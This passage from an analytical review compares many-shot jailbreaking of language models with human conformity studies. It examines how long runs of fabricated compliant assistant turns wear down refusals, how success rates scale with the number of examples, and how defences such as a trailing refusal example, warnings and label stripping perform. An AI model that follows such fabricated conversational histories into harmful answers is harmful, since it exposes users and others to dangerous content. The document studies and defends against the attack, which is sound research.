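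Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a model is best understood as playing a character. They compared it to a game of twenty questions. An honest human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model need not settle on one at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and rerunning the end of the game may reveal a different object that fits them equally well. The conversation gradually narrows down the model's character in the same way. On this view, each example in a many-shot jailbreak rules out some of the characters who would refuse. The model is then consistent with the character in the text, and this explanation doesn't require it to have a past of its own.

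The role-play view resembles the demand account in that both involve reading a role from cues, but it doesn't assume a desire to please anyone. It also predicts that the effect depends on the character, so the examples should have much less effect if one speaker gave the answers and the next turn belongs to a clearly different one.

In its pure form, the view implies that the Assistant is one character among many and that the model has no special tie to it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found evidence against the lack of a special tie. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading replies from any of the other four. A Llama base model showed no such difference. When the chat models played a pirate or a scientist,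 each still had the lowest entropy on its own text, but Llama's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default Assistant.

The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in models with about 70 billion. This suggests that training gives larger models some way of telling their own writing from a forgery. Asvin G. and Lindsey think this signal could help defend against jailbreaks that fabricate the assistant's words, but they didn't test whether models use it that way.

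### What changing the speaker labels showed

Several of these candidates make different predictions about whether it matters who gave the answers. One result from Anthropic seems relevant. In the insult test on Claude 2.0, Anthropic changed the speaker labels by translating them, replacing them with other words or swapping the user's label with the assistant's. This changed the intercept of the power law substantially but hardly changed the slope.

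The result doesn't rule out consistency or role-play, because the speaker's identity may still matter. In a separate analysis, Anthropic put unfamiliar labels in ordinary conversations and found that within the first few exchanges, the model's activations for them became similar to those for the normal user and assistant labels. The model was evidently working out which label meant the assistant, and from then on it could have treated the answers as its own under any label. The label changes also seem to have applied to the whole conversation, so the speaker whose turn came last had still given all the earlier answers.

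The result does rule out that the growth of the effect depends on the particular labels used in training. But this comes from one test, in which the NLL stayed roughly between 120 and 140, and a modest difference in slope would be hard to see over such a narrow range. Anthropic did not report a proper test, which would leave the last turn to the assistant and attribute the earlier answers to someone else, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their latitude quiz.

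### The argument that there is no human counterpart

Someone who thinks all these comparisons are misguided could argue as follows.

1. A model's weights stay fixed while the examples influence it, whereas experience changes a person's brain.
2. The model has hundreds of exchanges in front of it word for word, and no person ever does.
3. The model has no stake in anyone's approval.
4. The model accepts a forged history as its own, and a person would not.
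5. So no human process is the same mechanism as many-shot jailbreaking.

A model's weights do not change while it reads the examples, which explains why nothing in it corresponds to the lasting group standards of Sherif's participants. But this fact about implementation does not determine how the effect responds to circumstances while the examples are present. Fixed weights are the strongest objection to the comparison with priming, because some psychologists regard priming as a form of lasting learning.

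One important difference is that a model has a verbatim record of the earlier exchanges, while a person who had sat through two hundred of them would remember only the gist. But the model may also work from something like the gist if it compresses the examples into a task vector. And Claude 2.0 needed only about eight examples before it insulted people more often than not. A person could easily remember that many, though the dangerous requests took many more. No experimenter appears to have shown anyone hundreds of violations that were supposedly their own, so we don't know how people would respond to a comparable record.

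The lack of any stake in approval counts only against normative influence. Nobody needed approval to get stuck on the water jars.

It is doubtful that people always reject forged histories and that models always accept them. Choice blindness experiments show that people can accept a forgery, although those experiments swap a single photograph, not hundreds of answers about crimes and weapons, which anybody would disown. Models don't always accept forgeries either. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text in the assistant's turns that contradicted the model's usual preferences on trivial matters, such as indie games against blockbusters. When asked whether any of its earlier text was planted, Claude Opus 4.5 said so in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the kind of text, and it never said so about text it had written itself. It caught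 far more of the planted text under stronger prompting.

In about a third of the trials or more, Claude Opus 4.5 either recognised the planted text and went along with it anyway, or returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as planted. A model can therefore go along with a forged history without believing it, or at least without claiming to believe it.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A cash register differs from a shopkeeper in just as many ways, yet both can add. The argument needs a further premise, that at least one of these differences changes how the effect responds to circumstances, and nobody has established that. The argument does make a weaker conclusion likely, that no single human process matches in every respect. People face long records and forged ones, but hardly ever a record that is long, exact and forged.

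### The predictions side by side

The candidates' predictions differ most clearly when the prompt credits the answers to someone else. These predictions are extrapolated from the human experiments, and most have not yet been tested with many-shot prompts.

| Candidate | If the answers are someone else's | Another prediction | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational influence | Effect remains if the source seems reliable | Weaker if something else explains the answers | Models follow majorities and advice, but in short prompts |
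| Normative influence | Depends on whether that person's approval matters | No effect without an audience | The attack works without one, so this can't be the only cause |
| Consistency with one's own past | Effect disappears | Weaker if the record shows an outside reason for the answers | Kumaran and colleagues confirmed the disappearance in a latitude quiz |
| Set effect | Effect mostly remains | Same effect on harmless tasks, whatever the topic | Harmless tasks and mixed topics fit; overcoming a refusal fits less well |
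| Syntactic priming | Effect remains, perhaps weaker | Form carries over more than content | Models match wording, but by speaker |
| Demand characteristics | Effect remains if the user still wants an answer | Compliance rises with the model's confidence about what the user wants | Models yield to pressure, as Wu found; nobody has measured the guess |
| Playing a character | Effect shrinks if the next speaker is a different character | Effect follows whichever character speaks next | The label result fits, but training favours the Assistant |
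| No human counterpart | No prediction | Some response to circumstances that no human process shares | None established |

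## How the effect grows with the number of examples

The human processes that many-shot jailbreaking might resemble also differ in how much each extra example should add to the effect. Psychologists have studied this mainly by varying the size of a unanimous group, and their results are less settled than textbooks suggest.

### Asch's three and Milgram's crowd

Asch repeated the line experiment with different numbers of confederates. With one confederate, participants gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time. The rate was 13.6% with two, 31.8% with three and 35.1% with four. It stayed between 31% and 37% in larger groups, and was slightly lower with fifteen confederates than with three. Asch concluded that the number of confederates matters only up to a point.

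He thought a majority influences a participant by presenting another version of reality that is hard to dismiss. One person may be mistaken, but three who agree seem to represent what anybody would see, and a fourth only confirms it.

Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, points out that Asch's reports disagree about which group sizes he used. The largest majority is 16 in one report and 10 to 15 in a reprint a year later. A majority of eight, with 50 participants, is missing from the 1955 article, which lists majorities of seven and nine. The early rise in conformity is so steep that these discrepancies matter little to it, but they make it risky to fit an exact curve to Asch's numbers.

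In 1969, Stanley Milgram, Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz had confederates stop on a busy New York pavement and stare up at a sixth-floor window for a minute. When one person stared, 42% of passers-by looked up and 4% stopped. When fifteen stared, 86% looked up and 40% stopped. A single starer got about half as many people to look up as fifteen did, but only a tenth as many to stop. How quickly the effect grows seems to depend on how much time or effort the behaviour takes, even with the same crowd and window.

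### Social impact theory

In 1981 the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed a general law for such results. Social impact, in his sense, is any change in a person that results from the real, implied or imagined presence of others. It depends on the others' strength (their status or ability, for example), their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and their number. If strength and immediacy stay the same,

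*I* = *s* · *N*^*t*

where *I* is the impact, *N* is the number of sources, *s* is the impact of a single source and *t* is an exponent below 1. Because *t* is below 1, each source adds less than the one before. If *t* is 0.5, four sources have twice the impact of one, and sixteen have four times the impact. The second source adds 41% as much as the first did, and the sixteenth adds 13%. Latané took the idea from research on the senses, where perceived brightness and loudness grow as a power of physical intensity.

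Latané and Wolf applied the law to conformity in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (1981). In a 1968 experiment by Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley, students faced up to seven opponents on a version of Asch's task. Conformity was roughly 14% times the square root of the number of opponents. This curve accounted for 80% of the variation between group sizes, compared with 61% for a straight line.

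Latané and a colleague also asked 1,008 people on a university campus to sign "yes" or "no" to questions about the local newspapers. Some sheets already had up to 12 signatures, all on the same side. A single signature led about 20% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed to sign the same way. Conformity grew as 24% times *N*^0.38, where *N* is the number of signatures already on the sheet, and this formula accounted for 88% of the variation. The sheets resemble a prompt more than Asch's classroom does, because people saw only a written record of strangers' answers.

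Neither formula can hold for large numbers, because the formula for the students exceeds 100% at 52 opponents and the formula for the signatures exceeds it at 43. Any comparison with hundreds of examples therefore needs a different measure of impact.

Asch's results are also a problem for the theory, which predicts that the first source has the greatest impact. In his experiments, the first person to contradict a student had very little impact. Latané and Wolf suggest that the students may have needed a good deal of pressure before they yielded at all. If so, the first two opponents would have weakened the students' resistance without changing many answers.

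### Curves that level off

Other psychologists built the levelling off into their formulas. In 1983 Brian Mullen proposed that people conform because being outnumbered makes them self-conscious, and that the effect on a lone person is proportional to *N*/(*N* + 1). One opponent then has half the maximum effect, three have 75% and fifteen have 94%. A year later Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod proposed an S-shaped curve,

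*I* = *M* · exp(−4 · exp(−*N*^*b*))

where *M* is the maximum effect and *b* is greater than 1. One source has 23% of the maximum effect and three have at least 90%, which is much closer to what Asch found. Mullen's analysis and Tanford and Penrod's each favoured their own curve over Latané's.

Mullen's ratio also appears in Anthropic's simplified model of a many-shot prompt, where it is the share of attention that *n* examples get when they compete with the token at the start of the text. The same formula therefore appears in accounts of both embarrassment and attention weights, so similar curves in people and models would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

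Bond tested all three curves on 125 versions of the line experiment in which one person faced a unanimous majority. With two or more opponents, none of the curves fitted noticeably better than a straight line. Earlier analyses had favoured curves partly because they included conditions with one opponent or none. When people answered publicly and face to face, group size explained less than 10% of the variation between studies, whichever formula Bond used.

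The effect of group size also depended on how people answered. Each extra opponent raised conformity by about 0.06 standard deviations when people answered publicly and face to face, and by about 0.09 when they answered privately from separate booths. In four studies where people sat with the group but answered privately, conformity fell as the group grew. Bond suggests that a large, unanimously wrong group may make people suspicious, or that people may resist the pressure when nobody can see their answer. Four studies are too few to tell, and the studies in each comparison may have differed in other ways.

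Even the experiment by Gerard and his colleagues is less clear than it looks because, according to Bond, the groups with an even number of opponents tested only boys and those with an odd number tested only girls. In the review's line experiments, only Asch's largest group had more than nine opponents.

Bond argues that the shape of the curve depends on which kind of influence is stronger. Campbell and Fairey predicted in 1989 that if people treat others' answers as information, the first answer should matter most, because later ones largely repeat it. If people fear standing out, they expected the first person to matter little, since disagreeing with one person is ordinary, and the second and third to add more. In their experiment, participants estimated numbers of dots. The first person had more effect than the next two when participants had little opportunity to look at the dots and the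 others' answer was only moderately wrong. When participants had a good look and the others were far off, going from one person to three mattered more.

By this test, the models in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's study seem to have responded to other participants' word choices as information, since the first participant produced nearly half the shift that ten did. The slow start of many-shot jailbreaking looks more like normative influence, but it may only be an effect of the scale.

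### When many sources count as one

If people treat others' answers as evidence, the independence of the sources matters more than their number. In 1977 David Wilder varied whether the people who disagreed with a participant seemed to belong to the same group. Two separate groups of two had more influence than one group of four. Bond describes another of Wilder's comparisons, in which people who supposedly belonged to a "discussion group" had less influence than the same number of unconnected people, even though the group's members had formed their opinions before any discussion.

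A standard statistical formula gives the size of the discount. If every pair of sources has a correlation of ρ, then *n* sources are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, four sources are worth 3.1, sixteen are worth 6.4 and 256 are worth 9.7. The total never reaches 10. A careful observer's response would therefore level off even if he feared nobody's disapproval.

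In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which a long run of identical choices contains very little information. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants that seemed equally good at first. Each person has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own hint. If the first two people choose restaurant A, the third should choose it too, even if his own hint favours B, because two hints outweigh one. His choice then reveals nothing about his hint, so the fourth person and the hundredth are in the same position as he was.

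The hundred identical choices provide only as much evidence as two hints. The odds that A is better stay at (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, however long the run gets. About 16% of such sequences settle on the worse restaurant, even though everyone has reasoned correctly.

People often fail to discount opinions that aren't independent. Many of Asch's participants who went along with the group did so even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first person to answer. In 2007, Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues found that when one member of a group repeated an opinion three times, people thought it was almost as widespread in the group as when three members each stated it once. This experiment measured what people believed about the group's opinion, not whether they adopted it, but it resembles a many-shot prompt, where one source repeats itself.

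Whoever writes a many-shot prompt controls every example in it. Whether a careful reader should discount the examples for that reason depends on what the reader is trying to infer. As evidence that assistants in general consider such answers appropriate, two hundred examples should count as one person's testimony, and that person chose what to show. But they are also two hundred observations of the assistant in this particular text, and their common author is a reason to expect that assistant to keep behaving the same way.

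Social proof depends on inferring how assistants in general behave. If it were the cause and the model properly discounted repeated examples from one source, the effect should level off early. If the model is playing a character, it only needs to infer how this one assistant behaves, so the effect can keep growing. In Anthropic's tests of Claude 2.0, the rate of harmful answers was still clearly rising at 205 shots in three of the four categories. This is evidence against social proof with proper discounting, but not against social proof as it occurs in people, who are also influenced by repetition from one source. Nobody appears to have tested the discounting directly by attributing hundreds of examples in a prompt to varying numbers of separate sources.

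### Three curves and two scales

The table shows how the effect grows in Asch's experiment, in models told about a majority, and in Claude 2.0 when given examples of compliance with requests in the deception category.

| | Measure | With one source or example | Where growth slows | At the largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People facing a majority | Wrong answers | 3.6% | After 3 | 31.2% with 15 |
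| Models told of a majority | Shift toward the group's word | 22 points | After 5 | 49 points with 10 |
| Claude 2.0 given compliant examples | Harmful answers | 0.4% | No plateau by 205 | 72.7% with 205 |

When language models are told of a majority, their conformity levels off as the group grows, much as it does in people, unlike the effect of adding examples for Claude 2.0. So the difference can't simply be between people and language models. It could arise because one kind of prompt reports answers and the other gives worked examples, but the tasks were also very different, and the models were about three years apart. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested no group sizes between two and five, so the levelling could begin anywhere in that range. Some of it may also occur because the models that conformed most were already choosing the group's word most of the time, which left little room for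 an increase.

The choice of scale also affects the comparison. Anthropic found its power law in the negative log-likelihood (NLL), whereas Asch reported percentages. To compare them, one can convert Asch's error rates into NLLs and log odds. The last column shows the increase in log odds relative to people who judged alone.

| Opponents | Wrong answers | NLL of a wrong answer | Increase in log odds |
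|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 5.0 | – |
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 13.6% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 31.8% | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 35.1% | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 37.1% | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 31.2% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The third opponent has the largest effect when measured in percentages, but the first has the largest effect in log odds, as social impact theory predicts, and the second and third each add somewhat less. The first opponent's weak effect, which troubled Latané and Wolf, may therefore be partly a result of measuring in percentages. The log-odds result depends heavily on the error rate for people who judged alone, which is based on only about three errors in 444 judgments. If their true error rate were 1.5%, the first opponent would no longer have the largest effect in log odds.

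The effect levels off after three opponents on every scale, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the plateau. But the effect is an average over people who differed a great deal, and that average can stop rising once a group has won over everyone it is likely to win over.

The human theory and the model theory can have the same mathematical form if impact is measured in log odds. In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to models' answers, *N* examples add γ*N*^(1−α) to the log odds, which is Latané's law with *t* = 1 − α. However, Asch's data don't fit this form beyond three opponents.

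The slow start of many-shot jailbreaking can also be an effect of the scale. If the NLL follows a power law with no floor, the probability of the harmful answer is

*p* = exp(−*C* · *n*^(−α))

The probability *p* of a harmful answer follows an S-shaped curve as the number of shots increases, and it rises fastest where *p* equals *e*^(−(1 + 1/α)). With the invented values used earlier, *C* = 10 and α = 0.5, this point is at about 11 shots, where *p* is about 5%. The NLL has no threshold there, although someone who counted harmful answers might conclude that the model has one at about ten examples.

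For the same reason, Latané's exponent, which usually describes percentages, isn't comparable to Anthropic's, which describes the NLL. If both were 0.5, that would be a coincidence.

The horizontal axis can also mislead, because Anthropic's graphs give each doubling of the number of shots the same width. A curve can therefore look as if it is rising steadily while each example adds less and less. In the deception category, each extra example added about 0.8 percentage points between 16 and 32 shots, but only about 0.26 between 64 and 205 shots. After its slow start, Claude 2.0 showed diminishing returns, as people do, but over a much longer range. No experiment appears to have put one person against two hundred opponents, so it is unknown whether the human plateau would last that long.

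The number of examples may not be the right quantity to compare. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the prompt affected the attack's success more than the content of the examples did. If this holds generally, part of the many-shot curve is a response to length rather than to the behavior the examples show, and that part has no counterpart in experiments on group size. But length alone can't explain why a short run of insulting examples led Claude 2.0 to insult someone who asked about guitars.

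## What weakens the effect: dissent, stated rules and warnings

If two effects share a mechanism, whatever weakens one should also weaken the other. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied what helps people resist a group, and AI researchers have tested several defences against many-shot jailbreaking, so the results can be compared. A remedy that works only on people or only on models is more informative than one that works on both, because the latter may work on each for a different reason. For example, a warning might help people by reminding them of a rule, but help a model only because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

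### One dissenter in a group

Asch gave some participants a partner who answered correctly, either another real participant or a confederate. These participants made a quarter as many errors as people who faced a unanimous majority. Most of them felt warmly toward the partner and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

The partner might have helped because he was right or because he broke the majority's unanimity. To find out which, Asch also used dissenters who were wrong. When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the correct length, the majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate. When the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority, errors fell to 9%. A dissenter can therefore help without giving the correct answer. This doesn't rule out informational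 influence, because a divided group is weaker evidence that the participant has misjudged the lines.

In 1971 Vernon Allen and John Levine tested a dissenter who wore thick glasses and let the participant know that he could hardly see. He still reduced conformity on visual questions, though less than a dissenter with normal sight did. The reduction therefore depended only partly on whether the dissenter could see well enough to judge the lines.

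A dissenter who is also wrong doesn't reduce conformity on every kind of question. *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence* describes an experiment in which female students answered through an electrical signalling apparatus. A dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both types of question in the study, but one whose answer was even further off than the majority's reduced it only on visual questions.

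The results for the non-visual questions are probably the better guide to many-shot jailbreaking, because deciding whether to answer a dangerous request doesn't depend on what one sees. They suggest that an example of refusal should weaken the effect, while an example that only breaks the pattern, such as an assistant changing the subject, should do little. Nobody appears to have tested the second prediction on models. The results from short prompts are not encouraging for either, since an ally from the majority's own group who gave the correct answer made almost no difference to the models that Soffer and colleagues tested.

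### When the ally speaks

In 1975 William Morris and Robert Miller varied when the dissenter spoke. A dissenter who answered before the majority reduced conformity more than one who answered after it, perhaps because participants who had already heard someone share their view never faced unanimous opposition.

In one experiment, Asch had the participant's partner answer correctly on the first six trials and then join the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 participants resisted the majority completely. After the partner switched, errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had never had a partner, so having resisted the majority earlier gave people little protection. Errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean.

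If Morris and Miller's result carried over to prompts, a refusal would help most at the beginning, whereas if Asch's did, early refusals would help little if the same assistant later complied. Asch's experiment is the closer match because its early dissent, like an early refusal in a prompt, concerned different questions from the later ones. Morris and Miller's dissenter answered the same question as the participant.

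### Refusals among the examples

Anthropic tested early refusals by putting 20 of them before the harmful examples. They were Claude 2.0's own replies to 20 other harmful questions. With 205 harmful examples after them, the share of harmful answers fell only from 61% to 54%, and the reduction was also small in shorter prompts. (The paper's main text says that these figures are for requests about deception. Its appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories, which fits the undefended rate of 61% better.)

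The assistant in this prompt refuses 20 times and then answers 205 questions, much like the partner who later joined the majority. But a model that gave every example equal weight might behave the same way. The refusals were 9% of the examples and reduced harmful answers by about 11%, though these figures may be close by coincidence, since a model's success rate need not be proportional to the mix of examples.

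Chen and colleagues achieved a far larger reduction with a single refusal. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example after the user's request, consisting of a question about getting past security checks and a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the attack's success rate on HarmBench, as judged by the classifier LlamaGuard-3. It also includes the type of defence Anthropic had tried, here with ten refusals, for comparison.

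| Model | No defence | Ten refusals | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

SafeEnd also remained effective in longer prompts. With up to 256 shots, the attack success rate was no higher than 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

The extra text had little effect on ordinary use. No score fell by more than 0.7 points on seven tests of general ability and long documents. On two sets of harmless questions that look dangerous or that models sometimes refuse, Llama 3.1's rate of wrong refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one set and from 8.0% to 8.4% on the other. The largest increase was for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of the sets. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a reply.

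Chen and colleagues also moved the same safe example around in Llama 3.1's prompt.

| Position of the safe example | HarmBench | AdvBench (a second set of harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|
| No safe example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Placing the refusal at the beginning of the prompt removed about 9% of the successful attacks on HarmBench, close to the 11% in Anthropic's test. The refusal's position therefore probably explains most of the difference between the two teams' results. However, this evidence comes from one small model, and Anthropic did not report testing refusals at the end of Claude 2.0's prompt.

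Placing the safe example after the final request makes it the most recent example and also separates the request from the reply. Chen and colleagues did not report a test with a refusal after all the harmful examples but before the request, which would show whether being recent is enough. They did find that SafeEnd cut the success of two other attacks to exactly 0% on all four models. In those attacks, a user leads the model toward a harmful answer over several turns, without a long run of examples. SafeEnd may therefore work by making a refusal likely whatever came before, in which case its success would be weak evidence about how a long run of examples affects the model.

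The order effect in models is the reverse of the one Morris and Miller found in people. This is only weak evidence against a close match between people and models, because their dissenter faced a handful of others and nobody has tested a dissenter who speaks before or after two hundred people.

### The drift away from refusal

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and their defence by shifts in the model's activations. They first recorded activation vectors for harmful and harmless requests without any examples. They plotted these vectors along the two directions in which they varied most, and the harmful and harmless requests fell in separate regions. They then put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the request moved steadily towards the harmless side as examples were added, and with 16 it was entirely on that side.

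One reading is that the model stops representing the request as something to refuse. It would then be more like the very few of Asch's participants who insisted that the wrong lines had looked right to them than the many who knew the group was wrong and went along with it. But Chen and colleagues don't describe a comparison with equally long runs of harmless examples, so some of the movement may come from the length or format of the prompt.

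On their theory of implicit fine-tuning, *N* harmful examples shift the activations *Z* of a request *x* by

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(η/*N*) Σ ∇*Z*(*x*) · ∇ℒᵢ

where ℒᵢ is the NLL of the *i*th harmful answer, η is the size of the step, and ∇ measures how much a quantity changes when the weights change. A safe example is supposed to add a shift in the opposite direction:

total shift ≈ Δ*Z*(harmful examples) + Δ*Z*(safe example)

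This theory doesn't fully account for the team's own results. The first formula divides by *N*, so it averages the examples' effects. A hundred similar examples would therefore shift the activations about as far as one, but the observed drift grows with each example. The second formula is a sum, which doesn't depend on order, so it can't explain why the safe example works so much better at the end.

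Another problem with the theory is that attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A safe example after the request therefore can't move the request's own activations back, although the theory claims it does. The example can affect only later vectors, including the one from which the model starts its reply.

Chen and colleagues suggest that one refusal can outweigh many harmful answers because refusal training links a wide range of dangerous requests to a narrow range of refusals, which gives each refusal an unusually strong effect. They argue for this but do not measure it. SafeEnd could work well even if the theory is wrong, so its success is not strong evidence that implicit fine-tuning causes many-shot jailbreaking.

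### A written warning

Anthropic also tested a defence that used written warnings instead of examples. It put a paragraph at the start of the prompt warning Claude 2.0 that the question might be an attempt to trick it into going against its values, that it should reflect before answering, and that it was free to refuse. A one-sentence reminder followed the question. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, the defence cut harmful answers from 61% to 2%, and they stayed rare at every other length tested.

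The warning was at both ends of the prompt, while the 20 refusals were only at the beginning, so these results don't establish that stating a rule works better than showing examples of someone following it. Given how much position mattered for SafeEnd, the sentence at the end may have produced most of the warning's effect. A fair comparison would put the rule and the examples in the same places in the same model's prompt.

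The human counterpart of the warning is an injunctive message, such as the handbill that asked drivers not to litter. Like the faces on the Californian energy notes, the handbill may have worked by drawing attention to a norm people already accepted. Anthropic's warning similarly referred Claude 2.0 only to its own values and principles, without naming a forbidden subject or adding a new rule. Focus theory would also explain why a reminder just before the reply should be especially useful, since the rule would be in focus when the model answers.

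The warning removed about 97% of the harmful answers, while drivers littered the handbill 60% less often than one about art museums. The comparison is rough, but the warning's larger effect fits a simpler explanation for the model's response. Developers train chat models to follow written instructions, and the warning included an instruction for Claude 2.0 to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles. The model may have followed that instruction without any sensitivity to norms.

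Changing the wording could separate these explanations. The warning could convey an injunctive norm without giving an instruction, by stating that most people disapprove of answering such questions, or a descriptive norm, by stating that most assistants refuse to answer them. If only a direct instruction worked, the resemblance to the handbill would be superficial. A proper test would also vary the warning's mention of a possible trick separately, because people, too, are often harder to persuade when they know someone is about to try.

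Anthropic did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use. The warning stated that the question might be harmless, but it could still make the model refuse more questions it should answer. Until someone measures this, the 2% is promising but doesn't show that the warning is a practical defence.

### Training a model to resist

Ordinary refusal training and Anthropic's training on short attacks both raised the power law's intercept without changing its exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery did change the slope on log axes, and for insults the fitted value went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. On one set of harmful questions the slope became positive, at 0.010, so further bad examples made a bad answer slightly less likely.

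A positive slope suggests that the model has learned to treat a run of bad examples as a sign that it should refuse. Bond similarly suggested that people may grow suspicious when a large group is unanimously wrong.

William McGuire's work on "inoculation" in the early 1960s offers another human parallel. People read weak attacks on a belief they had never questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, along with replies to those attacks. They were then better at resisting a stronger attack later. Ackerman and Panickssery likewise trained Llama 3.1 on attacks that ended in a proper reply. But McGuire's participants were resisting arguments, and a many-shot prompt contains none, so the parallel is mainly in how resistance is built.

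The training left ordinary in-context learning intact on the one task that tested it directly, labelling digits as odd or even. But Ackerman and Panickssery had included number-sequence puzzles in the training to protect this ability, and it might not have survived without them.

The training's other side effects were mixed. The trained model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than the original. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with the original's 7.85, a difference well within chance. In long harmless conversations, however, two AI judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one, apparently because of their style. Other training methods can have worse side effects. Chen and colleagues report that one method, MUSE, reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 from 63.5% to 25.0% but raised wrong refusals on one set of harmless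 questions from 9% to 28%.

### Making the answers look like someone else's

If many-shot jailbreaking depends on the model staying consistent with its own past answers, it should weaken when the answers in the prompt no longer look like the model's own. Ackerman and Panickssery tested a defence in which the company hosting the model strips user input of the special markers that identify real turns, so the invented conversation has only makeshift labels.

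Without extra training, this raised Llama 3.1's share of appropriate replies at 48 shots from about 55% to 99% on one set of harmful questions and from 71% to 100% on another. For insults, the share rose from 3% or 4% to only 27% or 46%, depending on which AI judge rated the replies.

The consistency explanation predicts the results for harmful questions. Anthropic found that changing the speaker labels hardly affected the slope, but tested this only on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery found no change in the slope for insults either, so the two studies do not conflict, and the role of the labels may depend on the behaviour.

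Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B has trouble interpreting unfamiliar labels. If so, the examples may have lost their influence because the model didn't recognise them as a conversation, rather than because it treated the answers as someone else's. Repeating the test on a larger model would help distinguish between these explanations.

They also added vectors to the model's activations, including one associated with recognising its own writing, to try to make it treat the planted answers as the user's text. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal use of the prompt. This is only slight evidence against the consistency explanation, because the added vectors may have acted as noise.
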